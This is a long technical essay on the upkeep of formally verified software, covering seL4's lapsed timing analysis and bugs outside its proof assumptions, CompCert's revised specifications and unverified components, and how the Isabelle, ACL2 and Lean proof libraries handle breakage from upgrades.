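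Meanwhile, the kernel moved to 64-bit processors and gained the MCS features. A timing limit holds only for one binary on one processor, so the old figures no longer applied to any kernel a new user would run. Sillitoe and colleagues call the original analysis "completely meaningless" for today's kernel and write that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

The timing evidence was out of date, although no theorem had become false and nobody had found the kernel to be slow. The abstract specification defines the results of system calls but not how long they take, so a kernel that took a full second over every call would still satisfy it. The team's continuous integration could therefore keep rechecking the correctness proof without any sign that the timing evidence had lapsed.

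The guarantee also depended on data that the processor's manufacturer controlled. Maintainers can repair a proof, given time and money, but they can't reconstruct data the manufacturer doesn't publish. Trustworthy Systems archived the project and looked for funding to revive it on RISC-V, an open architecture for which some processor designs are public. Arm has since resumed publishing latencies for its in-order processors.

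### The revival on RISC-V

A German government agency for cybersecurity research funded the work. After their experience with Chronos, the researchers wanted an open-source tool that they could maintain themselves. The maintainers of one candidate, OTAWA, did not answer their messages. Another, Platin, is closely tied to a particular compiler, which they would have had to trust. The researchers chose Heptane and have contributed their changes to its public version.

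Heptane was designed for application programs, which end by returning from their main function and mostly use simple memory accesses. A kernel ends a system call with a special instruction that hands control back to the user's program, and it follows pointers to arbitrary places in memory. The researchers had to add support for both, along with missing RISC-V instructions. They changed 102 files, adding about 5,200 lines and removing 4,900. A recent graduate with no previous experience of timing analysis or formal methods did most of the work and needed five to six months. That is less than the team had feared, and close to the five person-months that the proof of the fastpath took.

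The kernel's size was a harder problem. Its 3,200 blocks became 1.5 million once the tool considered each one in every context, and at first the analysis never finished. The cause was the order in which Heptane calculated the possible contents of the cache. Suppose execution can reach block E either directly from B or through C and then D. Heptane analyzed E as soon as it had finished B. When it later finished D, it had to analyze E and everything after it again. The same thing happened at every branch in the kernel, and the list of blocks waiting for analysis grew to 600,000.

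The researchers changed the order of analysis so that the tool analyzes a block only after everything that leads to it, and repeats work only inside loops. The result is the same, but the cache analysis now takes about an hour, and solving the integer linear program takes another two hours.

The first complete run gave a worst case of about 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds on a 1 GHz processor. Sillitoe and colleagues call this only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They assumed three cycles for every instruction that does not use memory and ten repetitions for every loop, and they have not yet excluded any infeasible paths. Excluding them could lower the estimate a great deal. In 2011, doing so helped cut the worst case from more than 20 milliseconds to 1.6. Realistic loop bounds could raise the estimate, since one loop in the 2011 kernel went through as many as 1,024 address spaces.

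The researchers need true latencies before they can turn the estimate into a guarantee. They are using CVA6, a RISC-V processor whose design is public. They simulate each of its calculating units with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then try to prove that the delay can never be longer, using a model checker, a program that examines all possible behavior of a design. If the proof fails, the checker produces a counterexample, and they raise the limit or correct their assumptions about the inputs. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

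The researchers also have to prove the loop bounds and infeasible paths again. The tools for this now run on the RISC-V kernel, but a few loops have no fixed bound because they go through structures whose size depends on the running system. MCS introduced one group of these structures. The researchers can either express the timing limit as a formula that depends on those sizes or add more points at which the kernel pauses for interrupts. Adding pause points would mean changing verified code. Blackham and colleagues had already warned that pausing while creating or deleting an object leaves it half-built, which the whole correctness proof must then account for.

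Any eventual guarantee will be fairly narrow. The analysis covers a kernel compiled without compressed instructions or jump tables, running on a single processor core that executes instructions in order. The limit will not apply to a binary compiled from the same source code with different settings.

### Two bugs in verified configurations

Functional correctness also has gaps, which have more to do with the verification assumptions than with missing tools. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 22, 2026) describes two bugs that affected verified configurations of the kernel.

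The first is a crash on 32-bit Arm processors, rated critical by the Foundation. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities to frames, which are blocks of physical memory. To use a frame, a program maps it to an address through a page table. If the program then removes the page table, the address is no longer mapped, but the program keeps its outdated capability to the frame. It could then request cache maintenance on the frame, such as writing cached data back to memory. The kernel did not check whether the frame was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault in the kernel's own code and the whole system crashed.

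Every earlier version of seL4 had this bug, although Blackham and colleagues had written in 2011 that the proofs guarantee seL4 "will never crash". The proof is still valid because it assumes that cache maintenance works. It covers the C code up to the point where the kernel starts that operation, and Isabelle correctly derives from the assumption that the kernel reaches a state the specification allows. On the real processor, the operation works only if the address is mapped. The assumption is true for an ordinary request but false for one with an out-of-date capability, and in that case the theorem does not establish what the kernel will do.

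A more detailed model of the hardware would probably have exposed the bug. If the model had required a mapped address for cache maintenance, the team would have had to prove that the address was always mapped, and would have failed. The slides by Sillitoe and colleagues list among the current limitations of seL4's proofs the abstract treatment of caches and of the memory management unit, which translates addresses.

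The second bug concerns PAR_EL1, a register where Arm processors store address translation results. It arises when seL4 acts as a hypervisor, running whole guest operating systems side by side. When the kernel switches threads, it has to save the first thread's registers and restore them later, but it did not do this properly for PAR_EL1. One guest could write a value there, lose the processor to a second guest that overwrote it, and later read back the wrong value. The Foundation rates the bug medium severity because it affects the integrity of one register and depends on precise timing. Verified configurations had this bug too, because the proofs also assume that thread switching works correctly.

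These two bugs are a different case from the timing analysis, which went out of date. The assumption about cache maintenance was false from the start, as was the one about PAR_EL1 on 32-bit Arm. On 64-bit Arm, the register bug dates from version 9.0.0. The guarantee never held for programs that could trigger the bugs, but this only became known in 2026.

The severity of the crash depends on how a system uses the kernel. To trigger it, a program needs capabilities to map frames and to map and unmap page tables. The two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give components these capabilities, although a component that holds capabilities to unused memory could create them for itself. Many existing systems were therefore safe without the fix, because their design kept the assumption true.

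### Searching the unproved parts

The Foundation says one aim of version 16.0.0 was to validate assumptions. The team found some of the bugs fixed in that release while extending the correctness proof to MCS. Errors in the assumptions of an existing proof have to be found separately, by reading the code, testing it or modeling more of the hardware.

The audit of unproved code for version 17.0.0, later in 2026, was a search of this kind. In its announcement, the seL4 Foundation recommended that users upgrade for security reasons and thanked Anthropic for reporting problems. The Foundation did not separate Anthropic's reports by configuration, so they can't be counted with the two bugs above as cases of false assumptions in verified kernels. It also did not describe any of the issues as an error in proved code.

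The assumptions will still matter as the proofs expand. A month after the PAR_EL1 fix, Proofcraft (2026) announced the last of the main security proofs for 64-bit Arm and stated that the result holds under the listed assumptions.

### Which seL4 has a proof

A user who has "seL4" may not have a verified kernel at all. Build options select the processor, the hardware platform and features such as multicore support, and different options compile different C code. Each proof covers the code produced by particular settings. The results described by Proofcraft, by Sillitoe and colleagues and in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* add up to roughly this picture:

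| Version of the kernel | What the team has proved |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | functional correctness, security, match between C and binary |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | functional correctness, security, match between C and binary |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | functional correctness |
| 64-bit Intel (x86-64) | functional correctness |

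Even these rows overstate what the proofs cover, because a proof may exclude common features of the processor it names. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release* (2020) records the first verified RISC-V configuration, which had neither the fastpath nor support for the floating-point unit. Version 16.0.0 fixed a critical bug on x86-64 that allowed a guest operating system and the program managing it to run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The bug affected only configurations that use Intel's virtualization hardware for 64-bit guests, and the x86-64 correctness proof does not cover those configurations.

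Users can easily overlook such limits. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash on Arm systems that combine hypervisor mode with several cores. Nobody had verified that combination or tested it thoroughly, but the Foundation wrote that it was "generally assumed to be working". Default settings can also mislead users. Until version 16.0.0, the default kernel for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode saved and restored an extra set of registers, an option that the verification builds turned off. The Foundation has since changed the default to match.

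The guarantees depend on the version as well as the configuration. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Releases*, the Foundation guarantees working proofs only for released versions, although it tries to keep them working for the newest development code. For each release, it records the matching proofs and the Isabelle version that can check them, so the owner of an old product can still confirm that its kernel has a valid proof. But the Foundation normally fixes bugs only in the latest version. If a company built a product on verified 32-bit Arm with version 15.0.0, its proof still passes, but a program with the right capabilities can crash the kernel. To get the fix, the company has to move to 16.0.0 or later, and both 16.0.0 and 17.0.0 contain changes that can require it to rewrite its own software.

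## The CompCert compiler: revising the specification itself

Most of the repairs to seL4's proof followed changes to the kernel. In CompCert, the verified C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, the specification itself has kept changing. It gives a formal meaning to C and to the assembly language of each processor the compiler supports. A standards committee decides what C means and manufacturers decide what their processors do, so CompCert's developers have to describe things they don't control, and their first descriptions left a lot out.

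### What the theorem covers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, give a compact statement of the theorem. In simplified form, for every C program *p* and assembly program *a*:

compile(*p*) = OK(*a*) ⟹ every observable behavior of *a* is a behavior that *p* allows, provided that *p* cannot go wrong.

Observable behavior means the program's exchanges with the outside world, such as system calls, and whether it ever stops. The theorem says "allows" because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, either function may run first. If both print something, the C program has two possible behaviors, and the assembly program needs only one of them. A program goes wrong when it does something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and from then on the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing if compilation fails, so a compiler that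 rejected every program would satisfy it.

CompCert translates in many small passes, each with its own proof. *Formal Verification of a C Value Analysis Based on Abstract Interpretation* (2013) counts 11 languages in the chain, nine of them intermediate. Of these languages, users have to trust only the meanings given to the first and last, because a mistake in an intermediate language would either make a proof fail or cancel out between one pass and the next. Nobody can prove that CompCert's definition of C matches the C standard, because the standard is written in English.

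This is one reason seL4's developers check the output of an ordinary compiler instead of using CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé) quotes Heiser's explanation that his team cannot be certain the two projects make the same assumptions about C.

### The second memory model

All of CompCert's languages share one memory model, in which memory is a collection of separate blocks, one for each variable and one for each piece of memory that a program requests. A pointer is a pair (*b*, *o*), meaning position *o* in block *b*. Real memory is one long row of numbered bytes, but C does not specify where one variable lies relative to another, and neither does the model.

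*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes gaps in the first version of this model. That version completely hid the bytes that make up integers and floating-point numbers. If a program stores the floating-point number 1.0 in four bytes and reads them back as an integer, it gets 1,065,353,216 on real hardware. In the first version the result was undefined, so Leroy could not reason about machine code that works on floating-point numbers bit by bit. That version also let a program free the same block twice.

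Hiding the bytes protected the proof of an early pass that packs a function's local variables, initially in separate blocks, into a single block for the function's stack frame. The proof uses a memory injection, a function *j* that maps each old block to a new block and an offset. If *x* moves to the start of frame *s* and *y* to position 8, then *j*(*x*) = (*s*, 0) and *j*(*y*) = (*s*, 8), and a pointer to byte 4 of *y* becomes (*s*, 12). As *SECOMP* (2024) defines it, an injection leaves ordinary numbers unchanged and lets an undefined value become anything. If a program could build a pointer from ordinary numbers, those numbers would stay the same when the variable moved, and the proof would fail.

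Leroy wanted "unforgeable pointers and byte-level access" together. The second model provides both by storing numbers as concrete bytes and pointers as labeled fragments that don't match any number. It also attaches permissions to each byte, whereas the first model treated a block as a whole. A program can free memory only if it has permission to, and doing so removes the permission. According to a footnote in *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017), this more faithfully captures the rule that a function's local variables can't be accessed after it returns.

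Leroy merged the new model into the compiler on March 7, 2010, in a commit titled *Merge of the newmem and newextcalls branches*. It touched 76 files, added 10,378 lines and removed 6,210. Leroy, Appel and colleagues (2014) later published the design as a book chapter, *The CompCert memory model*. The commit's file list gives a good idea of where the work fell:

| Part of CompCert | Lines added or removed |
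|---|---|
| Old memory model (deleted) | 2,887 |
| New memory model (three files) | 4,891 |
| Proof of the pass that packs local variables into a frame | 2,543 |
| Global variables and functions | 1,733 |
| Events and external calls | 755 |
| Proof about the layout of stack frames | 669 |
| Proofs of ten later passes, together | 679 |

The proofs of the ten later passes, which include register allocation and several optimizations, changed by an average of 68 lines each. Of the 679 lines changed in total, 280 were in the proof of the pass that optimizes calls at the end of a function. Most of these passes don't change the memory layout, so their proofs needed only general facts about reading and writing, and similar facts held in the new model. The pass that packs local variables does rearrange memory, and its proof changed by nearly four times as much as those ten combined. This pattern resembles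 seL4, where the effort depended on how many invariants a change affected.

These counts are an upper limit on the changes the memory model required, because the same commit also revised how external calls are treated. They also can't be converted into working time. The proof that PowerPC assembly is correct changed by 110 lines and the corresponding ARM proof by two, which may mean that Leroy left most of the ARM repairs for later.

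The second model unrealistically assumes that memory never runs out, so a request for more always succeeds. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a verified optimization could in theory delete a programmer's check for failed requests, although they know of none that does. *A Concrete Memory Model for CompCert* presents an alternative that makes memory finite by mapping pointers to 32-bit integers, and proves that the existing model is a valid abstraction of the new one. CompCertS, a research version of the compiler, dropped the assumption of infinite memory, but Monniaux and Boulmé say this required a large extension of CompCert.

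### Eighteen years of releases

The CompCert project's news page lists 38 numbered versions, not counting minor updates, from 1.2 in March 2008 to 3.17 in February 2026. That is about two a year. The page and the notes for individual releases show several kinds of change, often in the same release:

| Kind of change | Examples | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Formal meaning or theorem | memory model (2010), floating-point arithmetic (2012), linking (2016), 64-bit pointers (2017), bit fields (2021) | about a dozen releases, nearly all from 2009 to 2017 |
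| New instruction set | 32-bit x86 (2010), 64-bit x86 and RISC-V (2017), 64-bit Arm (2019) | four, none since 2019 |
| New C features | `goto` (2009), 64-bit integers (2013), `_Generic` (2022) | about a dozen releases, the latest in 2022 |
| Newer Coq or Rocq | Coq 8.20 (2024), Rocq 9.0 (2025), Rocq 9.1 (2026) | at least 14 of the 17 releases since 3.1 |

The specification changed a lot in the first decade and has changed much less since. Almost every release still includes updates to keep CompCert compatible with new versions of the proof assistant. The five releases from 2023 onward mainly contain these updates, small bug fixes and better optimization.

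Some revisions corrected the specification rather than extending it. Until version 1.13, in 2013, CompCert did not properly define pointers to the position just past the end of an array, which the C standard allows and programmers often use in loops. Earlier versions had therefore been verified against a definition of C that differed from the standard on this point.

Other revisions responded to changes in hardware. CompCert supported only 32-bit pointers until version 3.0 (2017), which added 64-bit pointers and kept the 32-bit support, according to its release notes, so the developers now maintain both.

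A revision can also introduce a new gap. Bit fields let programmers pack several small values into one machine word. Unverified code in CompCert used to rewrite them into ordinary operations. Version 3.10 gave them a formal meaning and moved their compilation into the verified part. But if a program writes a bit field in an uninitialized word, the new specification treats the whole word as undefined, including the bits just written. Monniaux and Boulmé, who described this problem shortly before the release, knew of no compiler pass that would produce wrong code because of it. Correcting it would require changing the memory model again, to track individual bits.

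### Stronger theorems for older compilers

CompCert's original theorem applied to whole programs, but most C programs consist of files that programmers compile separately and then link. Several research groups set out to prove a stronger theorem, each working on its own copy of the compiler.

*Compositional CompCert* (Stewart, Beringer and colleagues, 2015) gave the first complete result. Suppose a function in one file passes the address of a local variable to a function in another. CompCert's proofs assumed that the second function would not alter certain private parts of the first one's stack frame, but they did not show that compiled code meets this condition. Even if CompCert compiles both files, the proof for each therefore assumes something about the other that has not been proved. *Compositional CompCert* left the compilation functions of CompCert 2.1 unchanged and proved a stronger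 statement about them, for translation from a simplified form of C to x86 assembly.

When the Compositional CompCert paper appeared, CompCert had already reached version 2.4. The main version has had 24 numbered releases since 2.1. The Compositional CompCert repository last changed in January 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects.

CompCert's maintainers added a formal account of separate compilation in version 2.7 (2016), using a lighter method from another group. The resulting theorem is weaker than those of more ambitious approaches, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that it still does not cover calls into CompCert's code from functions compiled by another compiler. But it became part of the main version, and its proof has been kept in every release since. CompCertM, published in 2020, extended the theorem to C linked with assembly code. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé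 still listed CompCertM among the more ambitious "proposals" for linking.

Koenig and Shao (2021) took maintenance into account in *CompCertO*, where one of their five requirements was to change existing proofs as little as possible. Earlier projects had forced every pass to satisfy the same general notion of correctness. Koenig and Shao let each pass keep a notion close to the one its old proof used, and combined these notions algebraically afterward. CompCertO's repository describes the result as a modified version 3.6 for x86 only. It lacks the first few passes, so nobody can build the full compiler from it. CompCert had reached version 3.9 by the time the paper came out, so CompCertO, like Compositional CompCert, was three releases behind at publication. *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) still uses one of CompCertO's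 relations between memory states.

Each proof still holds for the version of the compiler its group copied, but a user who wants the stronger theorem has to give up later work on the main version, such as verified bit fields.

For the newest derived version, Wang and colleagues used AI agents to translate the verified core of CompCert 3.17, the newest release, from Rocq to Lean for x86-64 processors. The Rocq files contain 149,038 lines, and the translation took about six weeks. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. The first audit found that 1,091 statements had become simply `True`, and Lean would have accepted a proof of each one.

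Errors that made a statement too strong were easier to notice. One theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its assumptions, which made it false. The agents could not prove it and found a counterexample. A statement that is too weak can be proved without trouble, so somebody has to read it to catch the error. Wang and colleagues have proved the compiler correct in Lean, but their evidence that its specification matches the original comes from audits and tests, including a comparison of intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs.

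### Bugs outside the theorem

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Ringer and colleagues report that Csmith exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert. It did find bugs in CompCert's unverified parts, including one that made the compiler generate PowerPC instructions with address offsets too large to fit.

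Mistakes of this sort have recurred on other processors. The notes for version 3.1, from 2017, list addressing overflows on ARM. Monniaux and Boulmé describe bad offsets on 64-bit Arm, and the notes for version 3.17, from February 2026, mention unsupported addressing modes there. The assembler often rejects such code, so the programmer at least sees an error.

The worst bug in Monniaux and Boulmé's review could make CompCert produce incorrect code on four processor families without any warning. CompCert's verified passes produce some pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which unverified code expands into real instructions. The code that expanded the memory-copy instruction incorrectly tested whether two operands shared a register.

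The specification of these pseudo-instructions also contained less visible errors. It has to list every register that the expansion overwrites, but on three processor families the list was incomplete. This did no harm at the time because CompCert never kept lasting data in the omitted registers. However, some pseudo-instructions overwrote the register that holds the return address, the place where execution continues after a function ends. Compilers often skip saving that register in functions that call no others. If someone had added this optimization for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, Rocq would have accepted the proof, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place.

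The developers have corrected these errors. Monniaux and Boulmé also proposed moving the choice between expansions into verified code and testing every case of the remaining unverified code. They found no bugs caused by the proof checker or by the tool that turns Rocq definitions into an executable program, although both get a lot of academic attention.

CompCert's developers have verified more of the compiler over time, but they have also added a feature that relies on unverified code. They added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. In 2022 they announced full support for unstructured `switch` statements, an old C idiom, on the project's news page, but according to the notes for version 3.12, an optional, unverified rewrite provides it. The bugs fixed in version 3.17 include errors in how the front end converts `switch` values and evaluates constants, both of which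 happen before the part of compilation that the theorem covers.

AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, offers a separate tool for some processors, called Valex, that compares the compiler's output with the final binary. Users can also choose to use only the parts of CompCert that the proof covers. Engineers working on TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear plants, strictly avoid extensions that lack a proof, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), and Rocq rechecks the proof whenever they build CompCert from source. In March 2026, CompCert passed qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The project says this was the first time that using a particular compiler had earned credit toward the certification of critical avionics software. It calls the qualification "a huge effort", which came in addition to a proof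 that was already more than 15 years old.

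## Proof libraries: keeping up with new versions of the proof assistant

CompCert's developers adapt their proofs to nearly every new version of Rocq, whether or not CompCert has changed. Anyone who wants to keep a large proof usable must do the same work. Some communities share this work by collecting many people's proofs in one library. The records of these libraries are the best evidence of how often upgrades break proofs, why they break, and who repairs them.

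### Why an unchanged proof stops working

A proof script depends on names and automatic tools that other people control. For example, a Rocq script might prove a lemma about the bank's withdrawals: if the amount and fee total no more than the balance, and the balance is at most 1,000, then the total is at most 1,000.

```
Lemma under_limit : forall balance amount fee : nat,
  amount + fee <= balance -> balance <= 1000 -> amount + fee <= 1000.
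Proof.
  intros.
  exact (Nat.le_trans _ _ _ H H0).
Qed.
```

The command `intros` turns the two conditions into hypotheses. The script does not name them, so Rocq calls them `H` and `H0`. `Nat.le_trans` is the library's theorem that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c*. If a new version of Rocq chose other names, or if the library's maintainers renamed the theorem, the script would fail, although the lemma would be as true as before. This proof is sturdier:

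```
Proof.
  intros balance amount fee Hfits Hlimit.
  lia.
Qed.
```

Now the author chooses the names, and `lia`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, proves the rest from the available hypotheses. The script no longer uses any library theorem by name, but it depends on future versions of `lia` being at least as capable as this one.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, recommended automation in *Set Theory for Verification* (1993). He wrote that detailed proofs break after the slightest change to a definition, whereas automatic tools generally adapt. When he changed the statement of one theorem, its old proof of 28 commands still worked unedited, though he admitted this was partly luck.

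A new version can also break proofs by changing how automation behaves. Luan, Sanan and colleagues (2025) describe a case from Isabelle2021-1 in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*. The developers had added a few facts about the larger of two numbers to the rules that Isabelle's simplifier applies automatically. An existing proof ended with `by auto`, a general-purpose command that uses those rules. The new rules led the simplifier down a path on which it could not finish, and it never backtracks. Replacing `auto` with `blast`, another automatic command, repaired the proof. The fix changes one word, but finding the cause takes much longer because any of several thousand rules could be responsible.

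That proof's failure is one of 12,079 that Luan and colleagues collected. They ran older editions of the Archive of Formal Proofs, the main shared library for Isabelle, under newer versions of Isabelle and its libraries. When a step failed, their program had Isabelle accept it without proof and continue, so that later failures would also show up. Each upgrade to the next version between 2021 and 2023 caused 1,886 to 3,007 failures, or roughly one for every 1,100 to 2,100 lines.

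In half of all the failures, the script named a theorem that Isabelle could no longer find. The researchers traced the causes in a sample of 890:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Something renamed or moved | 341 |
| A definition or theorem rewritten in an equivalent form, or deleted as redundant | 277 |
| Changes to the program code of Isabelle or its extensions | 103 |
| Changed automatic proof tools or rules | 62 |
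| Conflicting or missing imports | 50 |
| Reorganized modules | 23 |
| A definition that now means something different | 23 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Only a few of the failures were related to a change in mathematical content. Some did not involve a proof. In Isabelle2023, for example, the developers changed how tightly the symbol for updating one entry of a table binds to its neighbors, which turned some formulas without parentheses into syntax errors.

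The developers announce most such changes. In Isabelle's official list of changes, they warn that `blast` and `auto` may fail "in unusual situations" after one adjustment to how people declare rules. But Luan and colleagues found a change to an internal function that the developers had left off the list, and users had to read Isabelle's source code to work out what had happened.

Most repairs are small. About 36% of those the researchers examined only adjusted for a renaming or similar change, and 22% replaced the last step of an argument. Another 21% required people to redefine concepts and prove theorems again. Isabelle users can hand a failed step to Sledgehammer, a tool that passes it to several external provers and turns their answer into a proof script. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) calls it invaluable for fixing unfamiliar proofs. In the tests by Luan and colleagues, it repaired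 5% of the broken proof steps after the first upgrade, 20% after the second and 54% after the third. They suggest that the tool had improved and the failures differed between upgrades.

### Writing scripts that last

Maintainers have learned that `apply` scripts cause trouble. Many older Isabelle proofs are written this way, as lists of commands that each transform whatever goals the previous one left. Nobody can tell what a command in the middle is meant to prove without running everything before it. Such a script can break when a tool becomes stronger. If the simplifier now finishes the proof two lines early, the remaining commands have no goals to work on, and Isabelle reports an error. Of the 99 failures of this kind that Luan and colleagues found, 93 were in `apply` scripts.

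In a structured proof, the author writes out the intermediate claims and proves each one separately, so a failure stays within one claim. Maintainers who repair a broken `apply` script often rewrite it in this style. *Apply2Isar* (2026) presents a tool that automates this rewriting and tests it on 4,461 proofs from the archive. The longest proof it converted had more than 350 commands.

Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, uses linters, which are programs that look for undesirable patterns in code. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes one that flags any rigid command that works on the output of a flexible command. A flexible command such as `simp` accepts many kinds of goals and leaves a result that may vary between versions, while a rigid command needs a goal of an exact form.

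The seL4 team's proof scripts refer to groups of rules by name. Klein and Kolanski say a script should refer to `bit_sizes`, a collection of facts about the sizes of kernel objects, instead of the one fact it needs. When a fact changes, the team can update the collection without editing the scripts. ACL2 users guide the prover with hints, and Smith recommends trying to delete the hints once the proof works. He also advises importing as little as possible, since a change to a library can't break a file that doesn't use it.

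### Who does the repairs

Good habits reduce breakage but don't prevent it, so each community also has to decide who fixes what. The figures below come from the projects' own records:

| | Archive of Formal Proofs | ACL2 community libraries | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,042 entries, 5.5 million lines (2026) | over 9,400 files, 170,000 theorems (2021) | 1.9 million lines (2025) |
| Pace | new Isabelle about every 9 months | 10–20 commits a day | new Lean every month |
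| People | 8 editors, 1 administrator, about 15 maintainers of Isabelle | no figure | about 30 maintainers |
| Who repairs | whoever caused the breakage, soon afterward | whoever proposes the change, before it goes in | contributors within Mathlib, owners of other projects outside it |

The sizes aren't comparable as measures of content, and the Archive of Formal Proofs is still growing. Its *Statistics* for November 2026 list 113 more entries than the archive had in 2025.

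Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004, partly so that Isabelle's developers could see at once what a proposed change would break. Manuel Eberl (2025), one of its editors, says in his slides *The Archive of Formal Proofs* that servers recheck almost every entry whenever someone changes Isabelle or the archive, and that the person who breaks an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two. Eberl thinks it would be unrealistic to expect all authors to maintain their entries indefinitely. The disadvantage is that even a small change to Isabelle can break many entries, which may discourage developers from improving it.

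By 2024 the full check took one to two hours, too long to run after every change, so two developers built a system that spreads it over several machines. The check takes about 45 minutes on eight machines. The developers also stop making big changes before each release. *Plan for Isabelle2026 (October 2026)* (2025) allows five weeks between the first formal release candidate and the final version.

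In *AFP statistics*, Nipkow (2017) told other developers that people eventually modify roughly half the lines of an entry. He was recalling an old slide, and the figure includes authors' own improvements as well as repairs.

Automatic checks can miss damage done by central repair. People who edit an entry are only supposed to add to it, but Eberl says nobody checks or enforces this. Most entries aren't used by any other entry, so if a hurried repair weakened the main theorem of one, the archive would still pass all its tests. The editors guarantee that every proof keeps working, but they lack the time and expertise to guarantee that each entry formalizes what its authors claim.

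The ACL2 community tests changes earlier, before merging them into the main version of the libraries. Each change must pass an automatic check of almost everything in the libraries. A full check takes a few hours even with about 100 processor cores, but ACL2 saves a certificate for each file it has checked, so usually only the files that depend on the change need checking again. The same rule applies to the developers of ACL2 itself. They prefer changes that are compatible with old proofs, discuss the others with users, and drop those that break too many proofs or slow them down too much. Smith describes this policy as conservative. He gives no figure for how many people do the work, but says the libraries embody "person centuries" of effort.

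Mathlib's contributors also have to repair whatever they break inside the library. But many large Lean projects are outside Mathlib and depend on it, so their owners have to adapt them to its changes. Baanen and colleagues describe generalizations, reorganizations and changes of syntax as "exceedingly common". Contributors merged 667 changes in May 2024, according to the Lean community's *This month in Mathlib (May 2024)* (2024). Owners who fall too far behind may be unable to contribute their results to Mathlib.

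The maintainers make these changes to improve the library. Mathlib used to have combined definitions for structures with both an ordering and an arithmetic operation. Every new kind of ordering multiplied the number of combinations, and Lean took a long time to search through them. One contributor split the combined definitions into separate parts, which made Mathlib compile about 6% faster, but authors who had used the old form had to write three conditions instead of one. A similar redesign cut the computation needed to build Mathlib by 19%.

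For simple renamings, the maintainers deprecate the old name before removing it. The old name keeps working for several months, and anyone who uses it gets a warning with the new name. They do something similar for renamed files. People can then adapt when it suits them, provided they upgrade often enough to see the warning before the old name disappears.

Lean itself is the other source of change. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, counts 25 releases since July 2023, 12 of them in 2025. He argues that some design problems only appear at Mathlib's scale and that it is better to fix them early than to live with them. He has promised that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library, and that breaking changes will be rare after that.

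Mathlib's maintainers follow Lean's nightly builds to prepare for each monthly release. If an update forces an awkward workaround, they mark it with a note in the code, and a weekly report counts the remaining notes. Baanen and colleagues worry that the count draws attention to problems that are easy to count and away from others.

Maintainers' time is also scarce. In August 2025, Mathlib had about 1,500 proposed changes waiting, and the number was rising. Lean can check a new proof, but people have to judge whether its definitions suit the library. Most of the roughly 30 maintainers have other duties, such as teaching, so they have recruited a wider group of reviewers. These reviewers gave first approval to about a third of the changes merged in the previous year.

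### Moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4

Mathlib's largest upgrade was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which can't run code written for Lean 3. The earlier move from Lean 2 to Lean 3 had also broken existing code, with errors in about every other lemma. According to *Porting Mathlib*, the library then had only about 40,000 lines, and people rewrote it by hand within a year. By December 2021, Mathlib had more than 700,000 lines, and the Lean community's *Update on mathport (Dec 2021)* set the goal of a "semi-automated" port.

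The translation tool, Mathport, has two parts. One translates Lean 3 source files into Lean 4's compiled format, which makes the old theorems available in Lean 4 but does not produce scripts that people can read and edit. The other translates the same files into Lean 4 source as well as it can, and people have to correct the result. Nobody seems to have published what share of the lines needed correction.

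The main effort to port Mathlib began in October or November 2022. Baanen and colleagues report that the community ported about a million lines over ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, contributors left a note wherever they had used a workaround because a faithful translation was not possible. The port was finished by the summer of 2023, and Mathlib then contained well over 5,000 of these notes. Three maintainers dealt with more than two-thirds of them in early 2025, helped by new Lean features that had made many of the workarounds unnecessary. About 1,500 notes remained that August.

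The port also made Mathlib faster to build. Ullrich (2024), in *Are We Fast Yet*, compared the two versions on the same computer. A complete build took 48 minutes under Lean 3 and 21 minutes under Lean 4, and total processor time fell from 23 hours to 5. None of these records includes the hours people spent on the port, so that effort can't be compared with the time saved.

Owners of smaller projects had to arrange their own move. In September 2023, Kjos-Hanssen asked on the Lean community's chat site how hard it would be to translate some old files (*Lean 4 status*, 2023). One reply recommended Mathport. Another warned that this would probably go badly because the files were not set up as a proper project, and advised getting them all to build with current Mathlib first. An owner in that position has to catch up on missed changes before the translation can begin. No census exists of how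 many Lean 3 projects made the move.

### Isabelle updates in seL4

The seL4 proof is not in the Archive of Formal Proofs, so its own team has to adapt it whenever Isabelle changes. Klein and Kolanski list prover updates separately from changes to the code and to the proofs. They add that an update can break even the general-purpose libraries that the team otherwise maintains independently of the kernel.

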